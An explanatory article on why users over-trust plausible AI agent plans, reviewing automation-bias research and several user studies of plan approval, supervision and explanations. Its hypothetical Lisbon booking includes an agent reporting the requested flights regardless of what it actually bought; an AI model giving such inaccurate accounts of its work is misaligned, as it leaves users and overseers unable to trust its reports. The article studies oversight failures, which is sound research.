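# Over-trust in plausible AI agent plans, and why users miss wrong steps and actions

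## What over-trust means when an agent plans and acts

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools such as a web browser, a payment form or a command line. Many agents write a plan listing the steps they propose to take before they start, and a report when they finish. In between, the person who set the task usually has some chance to review, change or approve the work before it takes effect, which engineers and regulators call having a human in the loop. Over-trust occurs when that person accepts a plan, action or report that is wrong. The hardest cases involve plausible errors, which are wrong steps, actions or statements that look correct on an ordinary reading.

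The EU AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems, and companies that sell chatbots and agents advise their customers to check important information. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that users mostly lack the means to do this checking. Psychologists found the same problem decades earlier when they studied pilots, plant operators and doctors, and most of the terms used to describe it come from their work.

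### One booking, from plan to report

Suppose a user types: "Book me a morning flight to Lisbon on Tuesday and an evening flight back on Thursday." The agent answers with a plan. It will search for direct flights on Tuesday before noon and take the cheapest, search for direct flights back on Thursday and take the cheapest, enter the passenger's details, pay with the saved card and confirm. The plan reads well, but the word "evening" has dropped out of the return search, and the cheapest Thursday flight may leave at ten past seven in the morning. To catch this, the user has to hold the plan against the original request, clause by clause, and notice something that is absent. Nothing has happened yet, so a correction costs one sentence. (An experiment with 248 people tested approval at this very point.)

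Suppose the plan does include "evening". The agent can still get an action's parameters wrong, such as the airport, date or departure time. It may pick Thursday of the following week, or click on the row for 07:10 instead of 19:10. To catch the error, the user has to compare the action with the plan and with the airline's page. Whether they can do so depends on the trace, which is the record of steps, actions, reasons and screenshots that the agent shows. If the trace says "Selected return flight, Thu 07:10" rather than just "Selected return flight", a user who is still reading it can notice that the departure time is wrong.

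Before paying, the agent may show a permission prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse the next action, such as "Pay €214 to the airline?" The sum looks reasonable, but to judge the payment properly the user must check it against the itinerary, which the prompt may not display. After the payment goes through, fixing a mistake in the itinerary means paying a change fee or buying a new ticket.

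The agent then reports, "Your trip is booked, with a morning flight out on Tuesday and an evening flight back on Thursday." This matches the user's request, whatever flight the agent bought. Only the airline's confirmation, which the agent did not write, can show what was booked. If the user never opens it, they won't find out about the early return flight until Thursday. The mistake is then a silent defect, an error in finished work that triggers no warning and passes the checks provided.

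The error gets harder to catch as the work goes on. At the plan stage, the user only has to compare the plan with what they remember asking for. By the end, they need a document from somewhere else to check the work against, and a reason to look at it.

### Trust, reliance and the acceptance rate

Trust is an attitude, the degree to which the user believes the agent will do the job properly, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting an output and acting on it or letting it stand. The two don't always match. A user may doubt the agent but approve its output anyway because checking doesn't seem worth the time. Another may think highly of the agent and still open every confirmation e-mail.

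Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Trust is calibrated when it is high for correct outputs and low for wrong ones. The table below gives invented figures for two users, Anna and Ben, who each review the same 100 bookings, 90 correct and 10 wrong.

| | Booking is right (90) | Booking is wrong (10) |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | Appropriate reliance: Anna 90, Ben 81 | Over-reliance: Anna 0, Ben 9 |
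| **User rejects** | Under-reliance: Anna 0, Ben 9 | Appropriate rejection: Anna 10, Ben 1 |

Anna and Ben both accept 90 of 100 bookings. Anna accepts every good booking and rejects every bad one. Ben accepts nine in ten regardless of quality, so he accepts nine of the ten bad bookings and rejects nine good ones. We therefore can't tell from a high acceptance rate alone whether someone over-relies on an agent; if the agent is right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer would accept 99% of its work. A better measure is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, which is zero for Anna and 90% for Ben. Calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Experimenters can arrange this by planting errors, but a company that only logs clicks on "approve" can't calculate it from the log.

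Ben may never have looked at the nine bad bookings, or he may have read each one carefully and missed the departure time. His click would be the same in both cases, but a reminder to check might help only in the first. Whether people trust an agent, whether they check its work and whether they find the error are separate questions, and an answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

### Automation bias

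Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong automated advice. For example, a traveller sees "07:10" on the screen but pays anyway because the agent chose that flight. It also leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem, such as a 25-minute connection, because the system did not flag it.

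Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the research on this effect with a focus on health care. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes the work in detail. Among 13,821 papers, she found 74 relevant studies, most of them from medicine and aviation. Only four, all medical, were alike enough to pool. In three, doctors interpreted electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's faulty interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors in computer-generated or handwritten orders. People who worked with the computer's output made errors in 231 of 427 cases, compared with 172 of 407 for those who worked without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so faulty output raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter.

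People went wrong 54% of the time with computer output and 42% of the time without it. Most of the errors in the computer group would therefore probably have happened anyway, and attributing all of them to automation bias would overstate the effect several times over. For this reason, Goddard considers it clearer to count the cases in which a person had the right answer, consulted the system and switched to a wrong one. In the four studies that reported such switches, they made up 6% to 11% of cases. Those studies lacked the controls of the pooled ones, though, and mostly reported the switches in passing.

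The same systems also helped users. In one of the studies (Friedman, 1999), doctors changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 12% of consultations and a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 6%. In another (Westbrook, 2005), clinicians' share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of cases went from right to wrong. An aid can make its users more accurate on average and still introduce errors that they would not have made alone, which the average hides.

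The strength of the bias varies widely. The studies Goddard collected link it to inexperience with the task, low confidence in one's own judgement, high trust in the system, heavy workload and time pressure, but their results are not all consistent. In one study, harder trials led people to inspect the data more closely. The mix of errors also varies. Skitka and colleagues found more commission than omission errors in two studies, while Mosier and colleagues (1997) recorded a 55% omission rate in an aviation task.

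Experience gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops aren't directly comparable to a risk ratio of 1.26, because they combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The experimenters also made up the suggestions and chose the error rate of 12 in 40.

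### Complacency and being out of the loop

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) say it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of misplaced attention, in which people attend too little to whether the system is working or too much to what it recommends. On this view, a complacent user need not be lazy. Attention is limited, and it is reasonable to move it away from something that seldom fails, although the user may then miss a failure. People can therefore monitor a more reliable system less well. Several studies in Goddard's review found more complacency errors when a system was highly but not perfectly reliable.

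The best-known account of why monitoring is so hard, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is about industrial control rooms. Bainbridge observed that designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest, including watching for the automation's failures. She cited vigilance research from 1950 which found that people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log, a traditional remedy, does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Users can likewise click "approve" without taking in what an agent plans to do.

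Bainbridge's more troubling argument applies even to an operator who never tires. A plant installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer follows its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem "acceptable". But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is a doubtful standard for accepting them. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task". Such monitoring is likely to miss plausible errors, which seem acceptable more or less by definition.

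Taking over is difficult too. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching an automatic process doesn't have that feel when an alarm goes off. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this out-of-the-loop problem by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice, and then making the program fail. People with low situation awareness, or a poor grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide after the failure. A shift from actively working on the task to passively receiving information about it most likely caused the loss of awareness, and the amount of control people kept affected how much they lost. This suggests that a user who picked the dates and compared the fares for the flight booking is more likely to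 notice a wrong departure time than one who watched the agent do it.

### What changes with language-model agents

Much of this also applies to agents. But the older systems mostly gave readings, warnings or advice, and agents differ from them in ways that affect each kind of checking.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and she warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to recover. A language model hides faults differently, because its prose is as fluent when a plan is missing a condition as when the plan is complete. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy. It is less certain whether fluency makes automation bias itself worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

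Agents also work in long chains of steps that depend on one another. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the whole chain will be right only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A user who checks single steps will nearly always find them correct, and may become less careful. An early error can also carry into later steps, which makes it harder to notice. If an agent picks the wrong Thursday, it will use that date for the hotel, the airport transfer and the calendar entry. These will all match, but that isn't evidence that any of them is right.

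Mitchell and colleagues also point out that an agent's reasoning, tool choices, parameters and intermediate results pile up faster than a user can meaningfully review them. The user is meanwhile trying to get their own task done. Bainbridge had already argued that an operator can only really monitor a computer if it makes decisions by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even where that is technically inefficient. Few people would want an agent to work that slowly when booking flights, for example.

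It is also hard for users to know when to check an agent's work closely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. It lists recovery from basic errors in longer workflows as one weakness. Particular weaknesses may have shrunk since the report came out in February 2026. But as long as abilities remain uneven, users can infer little from success on a hard task about whether the agent will get the next easy one right, which makes it difficult to calibrate their trust.

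The agent's user has some advantages over a plant operator. The operator needed special training or displays to know what correct behaviour looked like, whereas the traveller knows better than anyone when they want to fly home. The user can also read the plan in plain language and question it. These advantages are greatest before the agent acts.

Once an agent has acted, its user is in a worse position than the doctors in Goddard's pooled studies, who received a wrong interpretation but still had to decide for themselves what to do about it. An agent can delete files, make payments or expose private data before anyone reads the trace. Stopping it does not always restore safety either. Bainbridge distinguished processes that an operator can simply shut down from those that someone must stabilise first, such as an aircraft in flight. A user who stops the booking halfway may have a ticket to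 Lisbon but no return ticket.

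## Approving a flawed plan: an experiment with 248 people

A mistake in an agent's plan is easy to correct if the person reading the plan notices it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to complete six everyday tasks with an agent that wrote a full plan before it acted. Three of the six plans were flawed. People who could read the plans but not change them trusted the flawed ones about as often as the correct ones. Letting people edit the plans or supervise the actions did not make their trust more accurate, although it improved the results of some tasks and worsened others.

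The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer language models have long surpassed, so its error rates don't describe current agents. The evidence about its users still matters, because people who approve plans today still have to compare a tidy list of steps with a request. Models also still make planning errors. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), four models failed most of the formal planning problems they attempted, which had solutions of 2 to 30 actions. The most frequent error was an action that was impossible at that point in the plan. Those failure rates don't carry over to everyday tasks such as booking flights, though, because formal problems are different.

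### How the experiment worked

The agent wrote each plan as a list of numbered main steps with sub-steps. It then turned each main step into a single action, such as a currency purchase, and filled in the parameters, so if a main step described two operations, the agent was likely to carry out only one. The experiment ran in a simulation, and no real money moved.

He and colleagues varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they supervised its execution. Of the participants, 63 could do neither, 64 could only supervise, 61 could only edit and 60 could do both. Editors could rewrite, add, delete or split steps, and could open a description of every action available to the agent. Supervisors saw each proposed action with its parameters before it ran. They could let it proceed, tell the agent what to change, or choose an action and fill in the parameters themselves. Nobody could change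 the plan once execution had begun.

The researchers recruited 347 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and kept 248. They dropped everyone who failed an attention check and four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans. Participants earned about £8 an hour, plus 5p for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

The tasks came from UltraTool, a dataset of requests for testing how agents plan and use tools. In a pilot, nine people rated how risky it felt to rely on the agent for ten candidate tasks, and the researchers then picked three high-risk and three low-risk ones. They scored the plans on a five-point scale:

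- 1: the plan does not cover the request.
- 2: the plan covers the request but breaks the format, for example by putting two actions into one main step.
- 3: the plan covers the request, but at least one step does not match the action it should lead to.
- 4: the plan covers the request but has missing or wrong details for an action's parameters.
- 5: the plan covers the request and gives all necessary details.

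| Task | Risk | Plan score | Flaw in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency: buy 10,000 euros with dollars, then sell 5,000 dollars for euros | High | 2 | One main step holds both transactions |
| Credit card: look up the debt, repay $12,000 from savings, check the bills for the next 30 days | High | 3 | No step looks up the full card number |
| TV repair: book a visit for 6 pm tomorrow and give the reservation number | High | 3 | The last step, notifying the user, matches none of the agent's actions |
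| Alarm: set it for 7:30 on weekdays, but move Thursday's to 8 in the evening | Low | 5 | None |
| Flights: London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning, back tomorrow night | Low | 5 | None |
| Japan trip: seven sights in a week, with hotels at no more than 10,000 yen a night | Low | 5 | None |

Participants answered two yes-or-no questions about each task. At the planning stage, they said whether they trusted that executing the plan could give a correct outcome. At the execution stage, they said the same about the execution process. The researchers turned the answers into two measures of calibrated trust:

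CTₚ = I(trust = yes, plan quality = 5) + I(trust = no, plan quality < 5)

CTₑ = I(trust = yes, result correct) + I(trust = no, result wrong)

Here I(...) is 1 if both conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise. A participant therefore scores 1 for trusting a good plan or distrusting a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over participants, CTₚ is the share whose trust matched the quality of the plan, and CTₑ is the share whose trust matched the result.

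A result counted as correct if the agent did what the request required, even if it also took harmless extra actions such as another flight search. The researchers also recorded whether the actions matched a reference sequence exactly. For example, when people supervised the unedited repair plan, 42% of runs gave a correct result but only 12% matched the reference exactly. The accuracy figures below use the more lenient measure.

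He and colleagues tested four hypotheses, and the results supported none of them. They expected people who edited plans to have better calibrated trust in those plans (H1) and to complete more tasks correctly (H2). They reasoned that editing a plan resembles debugging, which should put people in a critical frame of mind. They also expected supervision to make trust in the execution better calibrated (H3) and to improve task performance (H4).

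### Trust in flawed and correct plans

Calibrated trust in the plans averaged 0.50 or 0.51 in every condition. Someone who answered at random would get about that score, and so would someone who trusted every plan, because three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. The results for single tasks show that most participants were much closer to trusting every plan than to answering at random.

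In the two conditions without editing, everyone judged the same text, so we can calculate the share of people who trusted each plan. Only "no" counted as calibrated for a flawed plan, so the share who trusted it is 1 − CTₚ. In the fully automatic condition, CTₚ for the currency plan was 0.11, so 89% trusted it. Only "yes" counted for a correct plan, so the share who trusted it is CTₚ. We calculated the trust figures and the means in the table below from published averages, which the researchers rounded to two decimal places.

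| Task | Trusted the plan (fully automatic) | Trusted the plan (supervised execution) | Correct results (fully automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed) | 89% | 80% | 0% |
| Credit card (flawed) | 79% | 89% | 78% |
| TV repair (flawed) | 90% | 97% | 44% |
| **Mean, flawed plans** | **86%** | **89%** | **41%** |
| Alarm (correct) | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Flights (correct) | 87% | 84% | 98% |
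| Japan trip (correct) | 81% | 81% | 6% |
| **Mean, correct plans** | **87%** | **87%** | **66%** |

In the fully automatic condition, people trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the correct ones 87% of the time. People who were about to supervise the execution trusted the flawed plans slightly more often than the correct ones. Ben showed the same pattern in the earlier example, where he accepted nine in ten bookings whether they were right or wrong.

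Across all four conditions, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.056, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Plan quality correlated much more strongly with calibrated trust, at 0.723. He and colleagues take this to mean that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good. But most of the correlation follows from how they defined calibrated trust. If nearly everyone says "yes" to every plan, calibrated trust will be high for correct plans and low for flawed ones, even if no one judged the plans well.

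Experience did not help people tell good plans from flawed ones. Participants who knew more about language models or had more experience with automatic assistants trusted the agent more and saw less risk in relying on it. But their trust in the plans was no better calibrated, and they did not complete more tasks correctly. Experience with automatic assistants was correlated with slightly worse calibration after execution (−0.195), as was a general tendency to trust automation (−0.174).

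### An error in the plan and an error in carrying it out

The currency task went wrong because of the plan. Its first main step was to log in to the account, and its second was to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with one set of sub-steps for buying 10,000 euros and another for selling 5,000 dollars. Each set ended with a confirmation that the transaction had succeeded. A reader who compares the plan with the request will find both transactions, with the right currencies and amounts. But the agent turned the second main step into one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

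Splitting the second main step in two fixed the plan, and the editing screen had a button for this. Among people who could edit, the agent completed both transactions for 10% of those who did not supervise and 13% of those who did, or roughly 14 of 121 people overall. Nobody who lacked the editing option got a correct result. Supervisors who noticed the missing sale could not add it, because the plan had no step left for it.

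We can also estimate how many people noticed that something was wrong. No run of the unedited currency plan succeeded, so "no" was the only calibrated answer to whether people trusted its execution. Yet 52% of people in the fully automatic condition and 56% of those who supervised each action said they trusted it, although the run had left out half of the request. At the planning stage, 89% and 80% respectively had trusted the plan, so many people had evidently become suspicious since then. But supervisors did no better than people who had no control over the actions.

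One reason may be that supervisors judged the actions one at a time. The login and the purchase of 10,000 euros were both correct. The agent's mistake was leaving out an action, so supervisors had nothing on the screen to reject. To catch the mistake, they had to remember the whole request and notice that the agent had finished too soon.

In the Japan task, the plan was correct, but the agent carried it out incorrectly. The plan was to draw up several itineraries, ask the user to select one, and then book hotels within the budget. When the agent ran automatically, it chose the itinerary itself. It usually chose route 1, which did not match the request, instead of route 2, which did, and then booked hotels for the wrong route.

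Nobody could have caught this by reading the plan, and a close reader even had good reason to expect the agent to ask them. In the fully automatic condition, 81% of people trusted the plan. The researchers scored them as calibrated because the plan was good, although the agent produced a correct trip only 6% of the time.

Supervisors saw the choice of route before it took effect and could enter another. With an unedited plan, supervision raised the share of correct trips from 6% to only 23%. To see that route 1 was unsuitable, supervisors had to compare the routes with a request that, by the researchers' count, contained 11 pieces of information. The researchers cite the classic estimate that most people can handle only five to nine at once.

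Many people also failed to notice the mistake afterwards. In the fully automatic condition, between 61% and 67% of those whose trip came out wrong said that they trusted the execution. This figure is a range because the published averages do not show how the few people with a correct trip answered. Among supervisors with a wrong trip, at least half said they trusted the execution.

Planning and execution also fail separately in other studies. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) examines 104 failures in 204 agent runs and treats carrying out a planned sub-task as a separate phase, in which an agent may, for example, call the right tool with the wrong parameters. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) scores plans separately from their execution for a similar reason. If an agent plans well but rarely succeeds, its developers should look for the fault in the execution.

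He and colleagues examined 717 cases in which the agent had a plan with the top score. The agent still produced a wrong result in 235 of them, or about a third. In 48.9% of these failures, it chose the right actions but got at least one parameter wrong. In 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step, and in the remaining 2.6% it chose the wrong action. An invalid action is hard to overlook if the system displays an error message, but a wrong parameter is easier to miss because the rest of the action matches the plan.

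Most of these failures probably came from the Japan trip. Going by the published success rates, that task accounts for about 108 of the roughly 126 wrong results that followed a correct plan in the two conditions without editing. For the alarm and the flights, a correct plan nearly always led to a correct result. A single success rate for "good plans" would therefore be misleading, because approving a plan was very useful when it settled everything that mattered but of little use when it left an important choice for later.

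### What editing and supervision changed

The share of correct results in each condition was as follows.

| Task | Fully automatic | Supervision only | Editing only | Editing and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
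| **Average** | **54%** | **53%** | **47%** | **56%** |

People who could both edit and supervise did best, but their lead of two percentage points over the agent working alone was not statistically significant. Those who could only edit did worst. Editing significantly affected accuracy in two tasks, raising it for the currency exchange and lowering it for the alarm, so the researchers concluded that hypothesis H2 lacked support. Supervision made a significant difference only for the Japan trip, which was too little to support H4.

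In the alarm task, human involvement did harm. The agent's plan was correct, and with no human involvement it led to the right alarms 95% of the time. When people could edit the plan but not supervise, its average quality fell from 5.0 to 4.3 and the success rate fell to 75%. Harmful edits explain nearly all of the drop in success, since the rate was 94% when the researchers left out the cases in which an edit had made the plan worse.

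The researchers do not say what people changed. The plan's first heading, "Set the alarm for every day", may have misled some of them, because the sub-step below it correctly gives Monday to Friday. A careful reader might try to correct the heading and damage the plan. Editing also lowered the average quality of the flight and Japan plans, to between 4.6 and 4.8, and of the repair plan, which was already flawed.

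Most participants made changes rather than simply clicking through. Of the 121 who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Of the 124 who could supervise, 114 stepped in at least once to change an action, and in total they specified an action by hand 445 times. But much of this effort was probably misdirected. Editors deleted steps 394 times, although only the repair plan needed a deletion, and removing its faulty step took one click. That accounts for at most 121 deletions, one per editor. Some of the other 273 may have been part of sensible rewriting, but the fall in plan quality suggests that many were not. Participants often missed the error, and some changed things that were right.

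The experiment favored editing in one respect, because half of the plans needed repair. If an agent's plans are nearly always right, people who edit them have few flaws to fix and many opportunities to introduce new ones. A better agent could therefore make routine editing less worthwhile, even though someone would still need to catch the occasional flawed plan.

Involvement also took effort. The researchers measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Supervision affected the ratings for effort and for how well people thought they had done. People who both edited plans and supervised took longer, and the researchers paid them for ten minutes more than the estimated 30. One participant found the planning "really challenging" and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."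 Another thought the plans were far too detailed and doubted that people need to see everything an agent will do, as long as it gets the job done.

People who edited plans were also less confident about the planning, and people who supervised were less confident about the execution. The fully automatic group was the most confident at both stages. He and colleagues count lower confidence among the drawbacks, but that depends on whether the confidence was justified, and an agent that fails almost half the time does not deserve much. However, being less confident did not help people sort good results from bad ones. Calibrated trust in the execution was between 0.64 and 0.66 in all four conditions, so H3 was not supported. For H1, the only significant difference was in the alarm task, where people who could edit had worse calibrated trust in the plan. Some of them may have damaged a correct plan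 and then trusted their own version.

### Other explanations for the high trust

There are several reasons to be careful about concluding that people cannot recognise a bad plan. One is that the three flawed plans included everything the request asked for. They scored 2 or 3, whereas a plan that left something out would have scored 1. To see what was wrong with them, a reader had to know that the agent takes one action per main step, that it has no action for notifying the user, or that it needs a full card number to make the payment.

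This objection is especially relevant to the currency plan, whose only fault was breaking a formatting rule. The onboarding tutorial explained the rule, but people who could edit still seldom applied it. It is less clear how much the other participants learned about the rule, since the tutorial focused on the operations they would perform. Leaving out the currency plan makes little difference. In the fully automatic condition, people trusted the other two flawed plans about 85% of the time, compared with 87% for the correct ones.

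The experiment is therefore good evidence that people overlook flaws that depend on how an agent's tools work. Few real users know what happens between an approved step and the resulting action, so this finding will often apply to them. But the experiment does not show whether people would notice that "evening" is missing from a plan to book a return flight. More people might catch that error, because anyone can see it by comparing the plan with the request.

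He and colleagues scored the credit-card plan as flawed, so participants who trusted it counted as miscalibrated. But the agent carried out the task correctly in 78% of the fully automatic runs. Participants were asked whether executing the plan could give a correct outcome, and for this plan "yes" was usually the right answer. The researchers write in their appendix that the agent cannot complete the task correctly without the full card number, but they do not explain how this fits with the 78% success rate. For the Japan trip, by contrast, "yes" counted as calibrated although the outcome was nearly always wrong.

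People's judgement looks no better when their trust in a plan is compared with what the agent went on to do, which is arguably a fairer test. In the fully automatic condition, between 79% and 94% of people trusted each plan, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. They trusted the currency plan, which never worked, slightly more often than the flight plan, which almost always did. Part of this gap was unavoidable, because no one could have foreseen from the text of the Japan plan which route the agent would choose, but people could have been less sure about a plan that left the route open.

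The experiment can't fully separate the effect of a flawed plan from the effect of the task, because all three flawed plans were for high-risk tasks and all three correct plans were for low-risk ones. We would expect people to be warier of a currency exchange than of an alarm, and across the study those who saw more risk in a task tended to trust the plan less (a correlation of −0.293). If that was the only effect of risk, it should have lowered trust in the flawed plans and made people look more discerning than they were. But the tasks also differed in subject, length and familiarity, any of which might have raised trust in the flawed plans. Giving some people a flawed plan and others a correct one for the same task would have removed these differences.

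The participants also had little at stake. Across six plans and six results, they could earn at most 60p in bonuses, which rewarded good plans and correct results, not accurate judgments of them. People in the fully automatic condition could not influence the plans or results, so they had no financial reason to read a plan closely before saying that they trusted it. People exchanging 10,000 euros of their own would probably take more care. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 language model users, participants said they often verified outputs that mattered to them personally or professionally, but usually accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. These are self-reports, though, and the editors and supervisors in the planning experiment made many changes without finding most of the errors.

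The participants had not made the requests themselves, so they may have found some errors harder to spot than real travellers would, such as an itinerary that leaves out something the traveller has been looking forward to. The flight request mentions an important meeting next Wednesday and then asks for flights to Amsterdam and back tomorrow, and participants had no way of knowing whether that was a mistake.

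The experiment does not show why people trusted the flawed plans. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right, and cite research in which convincing but wrong explanations misled people who were checking facts. One participant's comment fits this: "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." But all six plans had the same tidy format, so there was no clumsy plan to compare them with. People may have trusted the plans because they read well, because they assumed that a system offered for such tasks would work, or because "yes" was the easiest answer. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the wording while keeping the content the same.

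## Explanations, revisions and length: why fluent wording raises trust

The 248-person study presented every plan in the same tidy format. Other researchers have varied what comes with a plan or an answer, such as an explanation, a revision, extra length or a confident phrase. These additions often make people more willing to accept an output, but most do little to help them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

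### A language model against a classical planner

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared plans from GPT-4o with plans from a classical planner. A classical planner is a program that takes a formal description of the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions, including the conditions each action requires. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal without breaking any of these conditions. The planner in this study returned the shortest valid plan or reported that none existed. GPT-4o wrote its plans as text, and nothing forced them to meet these conditions.

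In the task, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. It can pick up a ball only if it is in the ball's room and has a free gripper. The researchers showed all plans in plain English, so participants could check one by following the robot and the balls step by step. They didn't need to know how the planner worked, unlike the people who had to spot the fault in the currency plan.

Thirty people each judged two plans from each of four planners, in random order. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale when they first saw a plan and again after an intervention. For the classical planner and the plain language model, the intervention was a message telling them whether the plan was correct. In the explanation condition, the message also gave the reason, for example that the robot had failed to move one of the balls. In the revision condition, participants chose one of two lines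 in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line onwards.

Participants also accepted or rejected each plan, before the intervention in the first two conditions and after it in the other two. Accuracy is the number of correct decisions out of two.

| Planner | Correct plans | Trust before | Trust after | Correct decisions (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 100% | 5.68 | 6.27 | 1.76 |
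| Language model | 50% | 3.97 | 3.85 | 1.52 |
| Language model with explanation | 50% | No significant difference from the plain model | No significant difference from the plain model | 1.76 |
| Language model with revision | 50% | 4.12 | 4.45 | 1.38 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that correctness mattered most for trust. But after each plan from the classical planner or the plain model, participants learned whether it was correct. By the second plan they had a track record to judge by, which few users of a real agent get so quickly. The accuracy scores for these two planners aren't really comparable, because someone who accepted every plan would score 2 with the classical planner and 1 with the plain model. The plain model's score of 1.52 is well above 1, which suggests that people could judge its plans to some extent.

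Explanations raised accuracy from 1.52 to 1.76, a statistically significant difference, without raising trust. But the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and included the true verdict in every one, so anyone who believed them would have scored 2. The result suggests that people mostly follow a truthful verdict. It is much weaker evidence about explanations from an agent, which come from the same model that made the mistake.

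Revision had the opposite pattern. Trust ended higher than with the plain model (4.45 against 3.85), while accuracy was lower (1.38 against 1.52). Neither difference was significant, and the study had only 30 participants, so a larger study is needed to tell whether the pattern is real. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the model would correct itself, and so read the new plan less critically. Trust may also have stayed higher because people weren't told when a revised plan was wrong. Those in the plain condition had just heard whether the plan was wrong, but the researchers describe no such feedback for revised plans.

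The suspicion about revision is still reasonable. If the traveller from the Lisbon example asks the agent to redo its plan from step three, the new version may be better worded but still lack the word "evening". The same model wrote both versions, so the second deserves more trust only if the revision fixed something.

### Explanations of wrong answers

The best evidence on explanations that a model did write comes from factual questions. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had 80 people judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to fool readers, and half were true. Each participant judged 20 claims under one of five conditions, with 16 people in each. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those paragraphs.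 ChatGPT reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

| | Claim only | Wikipedia paragraphs | ChatGPT explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Where ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Where ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

On average, the explanations were as useful as the paragraphs, and readers needed about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, the explanations raised people's error rate by roughly 14 percentage points compared with no help.

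People spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many said that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted from the paragraphs, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. A fourth group saw both the explanation and the paragraphs. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they were evidently reading, but when ChatGPT was wrong they judged only 43% of the claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who had the paragraphs alone. These figures are rough, with 16 people per group, but seeing the evidence did not cancel the effect of a bad explanation.

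Each of these explanations contained a verdict, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reasons added to the verdict. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses gave only the answer, and others added an explanation, three clickable sources or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

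| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

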